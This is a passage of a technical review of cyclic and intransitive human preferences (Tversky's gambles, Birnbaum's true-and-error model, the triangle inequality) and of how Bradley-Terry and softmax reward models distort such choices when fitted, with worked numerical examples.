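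Birnbaum also included choices in which one gamble was plainly better, to catch people who were not paying attention. These checks can also flag people who were paying attention. Two participants chose the worse gamble every time, but they gave the same answer to 99% of repeated questions and seem to have been following a rule of taking the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes.

The last step matters because, without it, a person who has no preference must invent one. If they flip a coin for each answer, asking more often does not help, because the majorities still form a cycle 25% of the time with any odd number of answers per pair.

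Having no preference between two options is different from being unable to compare them. In an example Birnbaum uses, a person is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. They would always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but they still choose Paris half the time when the alternative is Rome plus a dollar. If the two trips were exactly equal in value, the extra dollar should have made them choose Rome every time.

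Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose a model with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be compared. Developers usually discard "cannot be compared" answers. Drago and colleagues argue that these answers are informative because they show where a person's objectives conflict. People can also answer this way because the question is vague or information is missing, but the model does not cover those cases.

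The model gives each option a score on every objective instead of one scalar reward. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each. The probability of an answer is proportional to e^s, where s depends on the answer:

| Answer | s |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Cannot compare | γ·\|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 + β |

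The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts "first is better" with probability 88% if the first flat leads by 3 on both rent and location. If the first flat leads by 3 on rent but trails by 3 on location, the model predicts "cannot compare" with probability 95%.

The odds of the first answer against the second are e^(d₁ + d₂). If we count only clear preferences, the model is therefore still a Bradley-Terry model, with the total score as the scalar reward. It can represent a person who hesitates, but not one whose clear preferences form a cycle.

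### Majority choices

The oldest of the four main tests is weak stochastic transitivity, the one Tversky used. Write P(xy) for the probability of choosing x over y. The test requires that

if P(xy) ≥ 1/2 and P(yz) ≥ 1/2, then P(xz) ≥ 1/2.

The adviser who picks a meeting place near her classroom fails this test, although she follows a consistent ranking each day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore conclude that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity is not evidence of intransitive preferences.

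The test also treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% majority, so it is unreliable when a person is close to indifferent.

### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that the adviser passes. If a person draws a ranking from some set at each choice, then for any three options

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

Any ranking with x above y and y above z also has x above z. Rankings that meet both conditions have a total probability of at least P(xy) + P(yz) − 1, so P(xz) cannot be lower than that.

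For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another student's adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices rank A first, B second and C third, but his sum is 1.1, which is over the limit. If he were drawing from a set of rankings, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

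Subject 1 also exceeds the limit. For gambles d, e and a, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.55 = 1.15. But each share comes from only 20 choices, so the sum has a standard error of about 0.16, which is about the size of the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of Subject 1's choices together, the result was far from significant (p = 0.34), even though six of the 20 inequalities failed.

Three gambles can pass either test and fail the other. Subject 1's majorities rank d above e above a, without a cycle, but these gambles break the triangle inequality. Gambles a, b and d satisfy the inequality, with a sum of 0.95, even though the majorities among them form a cycle.

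A simple set of five rankings nearly reproduces Subject 1's choices. The first is a, b, c, d, e, and each later ranking moves the first gamble of the previous one to the end. The table shows how often someone would take the gamble with the higher payoff if they drew one of the five rankings at random for each choice.

| Steps apart | Random draw from five rankings | Subject 1's average |
|---|---|---|
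| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

That does not make the explanation plausible, because one of the rankings (c, d, e, a, b) follows neither payoff, probability nor expected value, and Subject 1 would have to use it as often as the others. A threshold that varies from one choice to the next seems a more natural explanation, but we cannot tell from the shares alone which explanation is right. Birnbaum makes the general point that, even with five options, a mixture of rankings and a mixture that includes cycles can produce identical shares.

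Slips can also break the triangle inequality. In Birnbaum's example, which happens to have the same probabilities as the second adviser, a person always ranks A above B above C but slips on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. A person can also pass both tests while holding cyclic preferences most of the time. If they spend a third of their time in one cycle, a third in the opposite cycle and a third ranking A above B above C, they will choose A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds of the time each.

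### Estimating the error rate from repeats

Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses the pattern of answers as well as the shares. It assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed during a short session, so two different answers to the same question mean that exactly one of them was a slip. The probability of a reversal is therefore

R = 2e(1 − e),

and solving for the error rate gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2R))/2. A person who reverses 18% of their answers within a session has an error rate of 10%.

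This also gives a quick check on a record of cycles. If a person has a fixed ranking and the same error rate e for every pair, cycles should appear in e(1 − e) of their groups of three, which is half the reversal rate. Birnbaum's 22 participants reversed 13.5% of their answers within sessions on average, so slips at a constant rate would produce cycles in just under 7% of groups. The check fails if error rates differ between pairs. The person who slips on 10%, 10% and 30% of choices has an average reversal rate of 26%, which suggests cycles in 13% of groups, but they would produce cycles in 25%.

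The full model avoids this by estimating an error rate for each pair. Three pairs allow eight patterns of preference: six rankings and two cycles. If the person answers each pair twice in a session, there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible patterns of answers. The modeller finds the three error rates and eight pattern probabilities that best fit the observed counts, then fits the model again with the two cycles ruled out. If the second fit is significantly worse, slips and changes between rankings cannot explain the record.

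Choice shares pooled over all sessions can hide a cycle, as they did for S20, one of Birnbaum's participants. For the first 21 of 30 sessions, S20 gave a changing mixture of answers, often consistent with a ranking. In the last eight sessions, every answer fitted the same cycle. S20 answered four groups of three gambles twice per session, so this made 64 cycles in a row. A person with a fixed ranking and an error rate of 10% would produce that cycle at most 8.1% of the time. Yet over all 30 sessions, S20's shares satisfied the triangle inequality in all four groups and weak stochastic transitivity in three. The violation in the fourth group was too small to be significant.

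The true-and-error model's main weakness is its assumption that every reversal within a session is an error. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between gambles. People varied their answers even when the same question came up several times in a row, which Adamo and Coricelli link to deliberate variation. The model would count these answers as errors. But Birnbaum cites simulations in which the test for cycles still gave the right result when preferences changed during a session. The model also fitted three of his 22 participants poorly, including S20, although one hardly needs a model to interpret S20's last eight sessions.

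### Preferences that change between sessions

Comparing a person's reversal rates within and between sessions shows how much their preferences change. Birnbaum found that reversal rates averaged 18.1% between sessions and 13.5% within them. If these averages described one person, their preference in a given pair would differ between two sessions about 6% of the time. That is less often than they slipped, but a lasting change in preference doesn't average out over many answers as slips do.

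The changes were also gradual. Of the 22 participants, 21 contradicted themselves more when two sessions were further apart, and this effect was statistically significant for 15. Only four were consistent with a single pattern of preferences throughout. The participants completed all 30 sessions within two hours, so a record of someone's choices over several months could contain much larger changes.

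Birnbaum illustrates how a person might drift from a ranking into a cycle with a version of the additive difference model. It raises each difference in value to a power β. With β = 1, the preferences are always transitive. If money has diminishing value to the person, a β of 0.7 can produce a cycle in one direction and a β of 1.3 the opposite cycle. In each session, β is a weighted average of its previous value and a random one:

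β(next) = w·β(now) + (1 − w)·β(random).

A weight w close to 1 makes the drift slow. The model is only an illustration, since it cannot produce the most common ranking for two of the four groups of gambles. But it shows why a cycle may be real but not permanent. A modeller who mixes old and new choices could miss the cycle, or predict one that the person no longer follows.

### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the speed of answers to separate preferences from noise. They rely on a well-established finding that people decide faster when they favour one option strongly. A modeller can infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit t,

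P(xy) · F(xy, t) ≥ P(yx) · F(yx, t),

where F(xy, t) is the share of x choices that took no longer than t. In other words, x must lead among the answers that took less than one second, among those that took less than two, and so on for every limit.

Suppose a person chooses flat A over flat B 12 times out of 20. The modeller can infer a preference for A if A leads among the answers given within every possible time limit. But if B leads 4 to 2 among the answers given in under one second, the modeller cannot infer this, because the quick answers may reflect a strong leaning towards B on a few occasions and the slower ones a slight leaning towards A most of the time.

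Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply the method to gambles like Tversky's, in which smaller prizes are more likely to pay out. Participant 26 chose $500 over $475 in 55% of trials, $475 over $450 in 80% and $450 over $500 in 60%. These majorities form a cycle, but the last preference fails the response-time condition, so the cycle may be noise. Participant 27 chose $400 over $425 in 65% of trials, $425 over $450 in 90% and $450 over $400 in 60%. All three preferences meet the condition, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this cycle as real.

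The method was applied to two existing experiments, one with 60 people who answered each pair 48 times and one with 30 people who answered each pair 20 times. It was used to examine loops, which are series of pairs that return to their starting option. The method established a preference for every pair in 21% of loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. On average per person, 19.2% of these loops were cycles in the first experiment and 13.8% in the second. Only 19.2% of violations of weak stochastic transitivity passed this stricter test in the first experiment, and 39.6% in the second.

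Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that no model of transitive preferences and noise can explain the data. That conclusion depends on response times tracking strength of preference, as the adviser's case shows. On two days out of three, she ranks the alumni centre one place above the library and picks it. On the other day, she ranks the library two places above the alumni centre and picks the library. If she answers faster when the gap is larger, her fastest answers all favour the library, and the method correctly finds no cycle. But if she takes equally long every day, her majority choice leads at every time limit in all three pairs, and the method wrongly finds a cycle.

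Sampling error is also a concern, because the theorem applies to a person's true probabilities and the analysis uses observed shares. Participant 27's preference for $450 over $400 rests on 12 choices out of 20, or 60%. If you tossed a fair coin 20 times, the chance of getting at least 12 heads would be about one in four.

### The dispute over individual cycles

Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong distribution to calculate the significance of his students' violations. When a person's shares violate an inequality, the closest probabilities that satisfy it lie on the boundary of the allowed region, where the usual chi-square distribution does not apply. With the right distribution, only one violation was significant, rather than five. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

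Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data, and again only one of the eight students violated it significantly. They also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened for cycles, using two sets of gambles for money and one for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. One student significantly violated the inequality in both money sets, and nobody did in the prize set. Of the 54 sets of answers, 23 satisfied the inequality perfectly. Some of the sets of answers that passed contained more cycles than either of the two that failed, so counting cycles would have given a different impression.

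In their view, this leaves little evidence that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They estimate that their test would detect 77% of departures from the inequality, but they calculated this from departures chosen at random. Real departures may be harder to detect, as Subject 1's small excess suggests.

Birnbaum replies that a test based on shares can pass someone like S20, and that its statistics assume answers are independent. He reports that the answers in Regenwetter and colleagues' data were not. Other researchers disputed this in 2013, and Birnbaum rejected their objections. Regenwetter and colleagues doubt explanations that need error rates close to 50%. They also argue that allowing for slips as well as changing rankings would make significant violations even rarer. This is true of the triangle inequality but not of Birnbaum's test, which already allows for both.

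Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, attribute the conflicting results to different ways of modelling variation in people's choices. According to Birnbaum, they concluded that almost all participants were transitive. He notes that a later study by Davis-Stober and others, which let people express indifference, found that a lexicographic semiorder best described about half of its participants. Birnbaum does not accept that study as evidence of cycles because it also used only choice shares.

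Butler and Pogrebna designed new gambles rather than a new test. They gave 100 students 11 groups of three gambles and asked every question twice. For the group (15, 15, 3), (10, 10, 10) and (27, 5, 5), 59% of students chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second. A set of rankings cannot explain this, because even people like the adviser would produce cycles only a third of the time. Nor can slips, which produce cycles at most half the time if no error rate exceeds 50%. Also, 26% of students gave the same cycle twice, whereas only 0.7% of people with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate would do so. The other ten groups of gambles produced fewer cycles, between 4% and 35%.

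Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, tested these data with his own model. He estimated that about 29% of preference patterns were cycles and found significant evidence of cycles in four of the 11 groups. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, replied that the reanalysis broadly supported the original findings, so the two sides agree, at least on these gambles.

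A study of 100 people who each answer twice cannot show whether a few of them always cycle or many do so occasionally. Birnbaum designed his experiment with 22 people to distinguish these cases. The seven who showed significant evidence of cycles differed widely. S12 held the same cyclic preferences about 95% of the time, S17 cycled in two groups of gambles and followed a steady ranking in the other two, and S18 cycled only 8% of the time. For 20 of the 22 people, the most common pattern was a ranking, and cycles made up about 14% of all preference patterns. With the three gambles that had produced the most cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's study, the more common of the two cycles fell from an estimated 51% of patterns in that study to 2% in Birnbaum's. Birnbaum had changed the gambles so that one draw decided both prizes, and he recruited different students, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

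Recent work has not settled how common such people are. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions of expected utility theory on each participant separately. They found that most people departed further from the basic requirements, which include transitivity, than from the more controversial independence axiom. But those requirements also include completeness and never choosing a plainly worse gamble, so the result does not show how much of the departure came from cycles.

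*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity using Regenwetter and colleagues' own method. In its three experiments, people's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. This supports Tversky's view that cycles come from comparing options attribute by attribute. A test with one display may therefore not predict how the same person chooses with another.

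O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, found a similar pattern in another kind of inconsistency, between the gambles people choose and the values they put on them. When they used only the overall share of people favouring the safer gamble, 80% to 90% of experiments were consistent with stable preferences plus noise. When they linked each person's choices to that person's valuations and made stronger assumptions about noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of comparisons. In both disputes, summary shares can hide inconsistencies that appear in more detailed records.

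There is strong evidence that some people hold cyclic preferences for some gambles, at least for a time. But most people seem to follow a ranking most of the time, even with gambles designed to produce cycles. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming a ranking and to model a person's cycle only when there is evidence for it.

### What 1, 5 and 20 answers per pair can show

The table gives the probability that majority choices among three options form a cycle, for each of three people without cyclic preferences. The last column is the standard error of the sum in the triangle inequality, calculated from Subject 1's shares for d, e and a.

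| Answers per pair | Fixed ranking, 10% error rate | Adviser | Coin flipper | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% | 25% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 50% | 25% | 0.32 |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 75% | 14% | 0.16 |

The coin flipper's figure falls at 20 answers only because an even number allows ties.

With one answer per pair, a single cycle is weak evidence of a real inconsistency, but a modeller can still test whether the whole record contains more cycles than slips would produce. If the person repeats even a small sample of the choices, half the reversal rate gives a rough estimate of the share of groups of three options that would form cycles because of slips. The participants who judged AI responses twice agreed with themselves 68% of the time, a reversal rate of 32%, so the estimate for them would be 16%. A much higher share would justify collecting more answers, but would not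 show which cycles are real.

Five answers per pair are enough to rule out occasional slips, but not changing preferences. If the person chooses the same way all five times in each of the three pairs and the choices form a cycle, that is strong evidence that the cycle is more than noise, because someone like the adviser would have only a 0.2% chance of doing this. But the adviser has about a 10% chance of choosing in a cycle at least four times out of five in every pair. If the record includes the day or place of each choice, the modeller can check whether the cycle disappears when the choices are grouped by day or place.

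Twenty answers per pair are enough to test the triangle inequality if the cycle is strong. If a person follows the cycle 95% of the time in each pair, the sum is 1.85, about ten standard errors above the limit of 1. An excess as small as Subject 1's is still inconclusive with that many answers.

Spreading the 20 answers per pair over ten sessions, with two in each, is better than collecting them all at once. With ten pairs of options, this gives 100 repeated questions within sessions. If the person reverses 18 of them, their average error rate is probably between 5% and 15%. The modeller can also see whether a cycle lasts from one session to the next, but only if the answers are recorded in order. S20 gave 60 answers per pair, and the totals still didn't show eight sessions of unbroken cycles.

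## Fitting a scalar reward: what happens to the inconsistent choices

A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a cycle, but fitting one to cyclic choices still produces a score for every option. The scores look like any others, so the modeller needs to know how the fitting procedure treats choices that no ranking can explain.

### The fitting condition

Suppose a person compares options i and j n(ij) times and chooses i y(ij) times. The log-likelihood of the whole record is

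L = Σ y(ij) · ln σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where the sum includes each pair in both orders. At the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score no longer raises L. The slope of L with respect to rᵢ is

Σⱼ [ y(ij) − n(ij) · σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) ].

The first term is the number of times the person chose i, and the second is the number the model predicts. The slope is zero when the two are equal, so a fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts the observed number of wins for every option. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* traces this result to a 1979 paper by Fienberg.

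The condition does not depend on which rival an option beat. If the person compares every pair equally often, only the win totals matter, and the option with the most wins gets the highest score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes reversing one choice of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A. Each option loses one win and gains another, so the totals and the fitted scores stay the same. The fitted scores therefore cannot show whether a person follows a cycle, follows the opposite cycle or tosses a coin.

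Finite best-fitting scores do not always exist. If the person chooses A every time it appears, raising A's score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the exact requirement for finite scores, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, the person must have chosen a member of each group over a member of the other at least once. Someone who always follows a ranking fails this requirement, so the modeller has to add a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution. Choices that form a cycle through all the options meet the requirement, so getting finite scores does not show that the person has a ranking.

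### Two worked fits

The figures in these two examples are new calculations from the choice shares, not published results.

In the first example, a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. With 10 choices per pair, every option wins 8 times against one of the other options and 2 times against the other, so each has 10 wins out of 20. The model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

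Log loss measures how poorly a model predicts the person's choices. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. The fitted model predicts 50% every time, which gives a log loss of 0.693, while predicting the true frequencies gives 0.500. This gap grows as the person follows the cycle more consistently. If they followed it 99% of the time, the true frequencies would give 0.056, but the fitted model would still predict 50% and score 0.693.

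The second example uses Tversky's Subject 1, who made 20 choices in each of ten pairs of gambles. Each gamble could win 80 times.

| Gamble | Wins out of 80 | Average wins per round of all pairs | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| b | 43 | 2.15 | 0.12 |
| c | 37 | 1.85 | −0.12 |
| d | 39 | 1.95 | −0.04 |
| e | 40 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The fitted rewards are nearly equal. The largest gap, between b and c, gives a prediction of 56%, so every prediction lies between 44% and 56%, although the observed shares run from 15% to 85%. The log loss is 0.691, hardly better than a coin flip, whereas using the observed shares as predictions gives 0.562.

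The fitted order is b, a, e, d, c. It matches only 84 of the 200 choices, or 42%, so reversing it would give a better forecast. The order a, b, c, d, e, which ranks the gambles by payoff, matches 124 choices, or 62%, and no ranking does better. Predicting the majority choice for each pair separately would match 72%.

The best fit produces a ranking that is wrong more often than right. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises likelihood, not the number of correct favourites. The three largest gaps in reward, between b and c, b and d, and a and c, all favour the gamble that Subject 1 usually chose. The other seven all favour the wrong gamble, but they are so small that these errors lower the likelihood only slightly. The order is also mostly chance. Each win total has a standard error of about 4, so totals from 37 to 43 are too close together to justify ranking b first and c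 last.

Subject 1 had clear preferences in most pairs of gambles, but these cancel out in the totals. A modeller who looked only at the scores might therefore conclude that Subject 1 is almost indifferent among the five gambles.

### The ranking part and the cyclic part

A modeller can measure how much of a record a ranking leaves out. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, do this by splitting a table of pairwise preferences into two parts. For choice data, the natural measure of preference is the log-odds, ℓ(ij) = ln(P(i over j) / P(j over i)), because the Bradley-Terry model sets it equal to rᵢ − rⱼ. When the person has compared all n options equally often, the split works as follows:

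1. Give each option a score sᵢ, the sum of its log-odds against all its rivals divided by n.
2. The ranking part for each pair is sᵢ − sⱼ.
3. The cyclic part is whatever remains of the log-odds.

For example, the second adviser from the discussion of the triangle inequality chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%.

| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
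| A over B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B over C | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| A over C | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. His majority choices still form a ranking, because the ranking part outweighs the cyclic part in the one pair where they conflict. If the ranking part is α for each neighbouring pair and the cyclic part is β, the preferences form a cycle only when α is less than β/2 (Singh and Davidov, 2024, *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*). For the first adviser, whose three majorities are all two thirds, α is zero and the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

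Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the general test. Scores that reproduce every log-odds exactly exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs. For A, B and C, this means

ℓ(AB) + ℓ(BC) + ℓ(CA) = 0.

The second adviser's sum is 2.2 + 2.2 − 0.8 = 3.6, so no scalar reward fits him exactly. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent test, in which a scalar reward fits a person exactly if they are as likely to go round the loop in one direction (A over B, B over C, C over A) as in the other.

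If the person has compared every pair of options, checking every group of three is enough to detect any inconsistency. The check can miss inconsistencies when some pairs haven't been compared. Jiang and colleagues show a set of comparisons that is consistent in every group of three but inconsistent around a loop of six options.

With many options, the cyclic part has far more degrees of freedom than the ranking part. Fang and colleagues point out that n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters. Five gambles therefore have ten probabilities, with four degrees of freedom for the scores and six for the cyclic part. Twenty options have 190 probabilities, with 19 degrees of freedom for the scores and 171 for the cyclic part.

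The cyclic part accounts for about 98% of the sum of squares of Subject 1's log-odds, and the ranking part for about 2%. Sampling error alone always produces some cyclic part, so the modeller needs to test whether this one is larger than chance would explain. A standard test compares the likelihood of the choices under the fitted model with their likelihood under the observed shares. For Subject 1 the statistic is about 52 on 6 degrees of freedom, far larger than chance would produce if the choices were independent.

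That result rejects the Bradley-Terry model, but rejecting the model is much easier than showing that someone's preferences are cyclic. Subject 1 did not significantly violate the triangle inequality. With enough data, the test would also reject the model for a person who draws from several rankings, or who makes mistakes equally often in every pair.

Xing applied a similar test to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from two AI models. Across 32 models and 15,001 votes, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds. To see how much of this was sampling error, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes. Their cyclic part averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the sets reached 4.2%. The votes came from many people and many prompts, so disagreement between voters could explain the excess, as Xing acknowledges. But the method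 works equally well on one person's record. It adds half a win to each side of every pair, which keeps the log-odds finite even when the person always makes the same choice.

Xing also gives a rule of thumb that ignoring the cyclic part increases log loss by about one eighth of the average squared cyclic log-odds. For a cycle in which every preference is 60%, the rule gives an increase of 0.021, and the exact figure is 0.020. For the 80% cycle, it gives 0.240 and the exact figure is 0.193, so the rule overestimates the increase when preferences are strong.

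Some people's preference cycles involve only a few options. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who cannot settle on a ranking of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. One person could have the same pattern. A scalar reward would then predict choices between the groups well and fail only on choices within a group.

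### When the fit reorders a consistent person

A cyclic part in a person's choices can change the fitted order even when their majority choices form a perfect ranking. In Xing's example, the person chooses A over B about 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so the majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But over one round of all three pairs, A wins 1.20 times on average and B wins 1.28 times, so the fitted model puts B first.

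Xing's explanation is limited attention. The advantages of A are hard to notice, so the person often misses them, while the difference between B and C is obvious. A share close to 50% can mean that two options are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to see, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a small difference in reward in both cases. Xing proves that no amount of choice data alone can distinguish the two explanations. Tversky's gambles raise the same problem, because he deliberately made the probabilities hard to compare.

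The measure of preference also affects how the options are ranked. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, warn that with win-or-lose data, the fitted scores need not match the ranking part of the log-odds, even when every pair has the same number of trials. Suppose someone chooses A over B 65% of the time, A over C 75% and B over C 95%. A has the most wins, so the fitted model ranks A first. But log-odds give extra weight to near-certain choices, so B scores highest in the ranking part. The two methods always agree for a person whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

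### Which pairs the person sees

The selection of pairs can determine which option gets the highest score when a person's choices are cyclic, but it affects only the precision of the scores when their choices fit a scalar reward.

The person in the earlier example chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. If the record contains the same number of choices for each pair, the three scores are equal. The record could instead contain 40 choices for each of two pairs and only 10 for the third.

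| Pair with only 10 choices | Fitted order | Prediction for that pair | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | A over C, 78% | 20% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B over A, 78% | 20% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C over B, 78% | 20% |

The same person gets three different rankings, each with a different favourite. The frequent pairs determine the scores, and the rare pair has too few choices to correct them. If the rare pair is missing altogether, the model infers from the other two that the person will choose the first option over the last one 94% of the time. Nothing in the record contradicts this, because only the missing pair would have revealed the cycle.

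Pukdee and colleagues show that how often each pair is sampled can change the fitted scores. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The weights make no difference if the model can match every pair. Otherwise, the fit favours common pairs, even when that makes the predictions for rare pairs worse.

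Singh and Davidov prove a matching result for data that record how strongly a person prefers one option to another, rather than only which option they chose. As the data grow, the fitted scores approach limits, and these limits are independent of how often each pair appears if and only if a scalar reward describes the preferences exactly. In one of their examples, the fourth of four items has the lowest score when all six pairs are equally common, but ties for the highest when the data contain only the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

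Everyday records seldom cover every pair of options equally. Someone may choose between the same two lunch places every week and see a third only when travelling. Preferences also affect which pairs come up, because people stop considering options they dislike. Fang and colleagues note that the usual statistical theory assumes that which pairs are compared does not depend on how good the options are.

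The modeller can refit the scores with every pair weighted equally, or with one frequent pair left out. If the order changes by more than sampling error would explain, the ranking partly reflects how the choices were collected.

### An attraction effect in the softmax form

The softmax form extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger menus. The probability of picking an option is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the menu. As with pairs, fitting requires that each option's expected number of picks, summed over all menus, equal the number of times the person picked it.

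Suppose a shopper chooses between the target and competitor beers 100 times without a decoy and 100 times with one, and the decoy raises the target's share from 40% to 55%. A softmax model fitted to all 200 choices averages the two shares.

| Menu | Option | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoy | Target | 40% | 48% |
| | Competitor | 60% | 52% |
| With decoy | Target | 55% | 47% |
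| | Competitor | 43% | 51% |
| | Decoy | 2% | 2% |

The model matches the shopper's total of 95 target choices across both menus. But it ranks the wrong option first when the decoy is present, and it predicts that adding the decoy will slightly lower the target's share. Any set of scores would predict a fall, because a new option adds a positive term to the sum in the denominator and so lowers every existing option's share.

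Neither collecting more data on the same two menus nor leaving one menu out will help. A model fitted only to the menus without the decoy would predict a target share of about 39% when the decoy appears, but the actual share is 55%.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the menu

These failures all occur because the score depends only on the option. A larger neural network does not remove them, because it still gives each option x a single number, r(x). A reward model for AI responses can score the same response well for one prompt and badly for another, but for any fixed prompt, its scores still give a single ranking of the responses.

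If the inconsistency comes from a circumstance that applies to every option, such as the day of the week, the modeller can include that circumstance in the score. For the adviser who picks the meeting place nearest her classroom, each place then has a separate score for each day, and the cycle disappears.

Fang and colleagues distinguish an option's permanent features from those that vary between comparisons. A coffee shop's number of tables is permanent, but its distance from the classroom the adviser is using that day varies, as does whether it appears first in a list. When each option already has its own score, only the varying features can improve the fit, because the scores can already account for any effect of the permanent ones.

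To fit an attraction effect, the reward needs a feature that depends on the other options, such as whether an option beats another one outright. In the beer example, the target's log-odds against the competitor are −0.41 without the decoy and 0.25 with it. A bonus of 0.65 for any option that beats another outright reproduces both sets of shares exactly. Fitting Subject 1's choices would similarly require a feature that compares the two gambles, such as whether their probabilities look the same. Okahara and colleagues allow for such features and add a separate cyclic term, which shrinks towards zero when the data do not support it.

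A score that depends on the menu is less convenient than a scalar reward. The modeller can no longer store a single value for the target beer and compare it with any other beer's, because the target's score changes when the decoy is offered with it. If the score may depend on the rival in any way, the model can match every pair in the record but has no basis for predicting a new one. The bonus avoids this problem because it applies one rule to every menu.

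### What smoothing gains for a noisy but consistent person

So far the fitted scores have lost information that a modeller might want. But if the person does have a ranking, the same averaging removes the effect of occasional mistakes.

Suppose someone ranks six flats from A down to F. They compare each pair five times and choose the higher-ranked flat four times, except with B and D, where they happen to choose D three times. The majorities now contain a cycle, with B over C, C over D and D over B. The win totals are 20 for A, 15 for B, 14 for C, 13 for D, 8 for E and 5 for F. The fitted rewards follow the same order as these totals, so they recover the person's true ranking. The model predicts that the person will choose B over D with a probability of about 58%, although they did so in only 40% of their comparisons of that pair.

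The correction works because B and D have also each faced four other flats, and those 40 choices show that B is better. Singh and Davidov calculate how much comparisons with other options help when the data record strength of preference. If K options are compared equally often and a scalar reward is correct, the difference between two fitted scores is about K/2 times as precise as an estimate from that pair alone. The ratio is the same for win-or-lose choices when the options are close in value.

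With 20 options, fitting scores to all the choices together needs a tenth as many choices as treating each pair separately, for the same accuracy. Suppose a person chooses one option over another two thirds of the time, and the modeller has five answers for each pair. The majority of those five answers will favour the wrong option 21% of the time. If the other comparisons are about equally close, the fitted scores will favour the wrong option only about 1% of the time. To match that using each pair's answers alone, the modeller would need around 50 answers per pair, or 9,500 choices instead of 950.

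Smoothing can still distort the predicted probabilities for a consistent person. Someone who ranks A above B above C might choose the better option 90% of the time in every pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are rarer when the options are further apart, so it predicts 84% for the neighbouring pairs and 96% for A against C. It predicts the right favourite in all three pairs, but its log loss is 0.349, compared with 0.325 for the true probabilities. This excess of 0.024 is small next to the model's excess of 0.193 on the 80% cycle.

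Smoothing also reduces the number of pairs the person has to compare. The modeller can estimate scores for 100 flats from a subset of the 4,950 pairs, as long as chains of comparisons link every flat to the others. Predictions for the missing pairs are reasonable if the person has a ranking, but they rely on the same inference that gave a 94% probability to a choice the cyclic person makes 20% of the time.

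A flat that has just come on the market has no comparisons at all. To predict choices about it, the modeller can compute the reward from features, for example

r(flat) = −w₁ · rent − w₂ · travel time.

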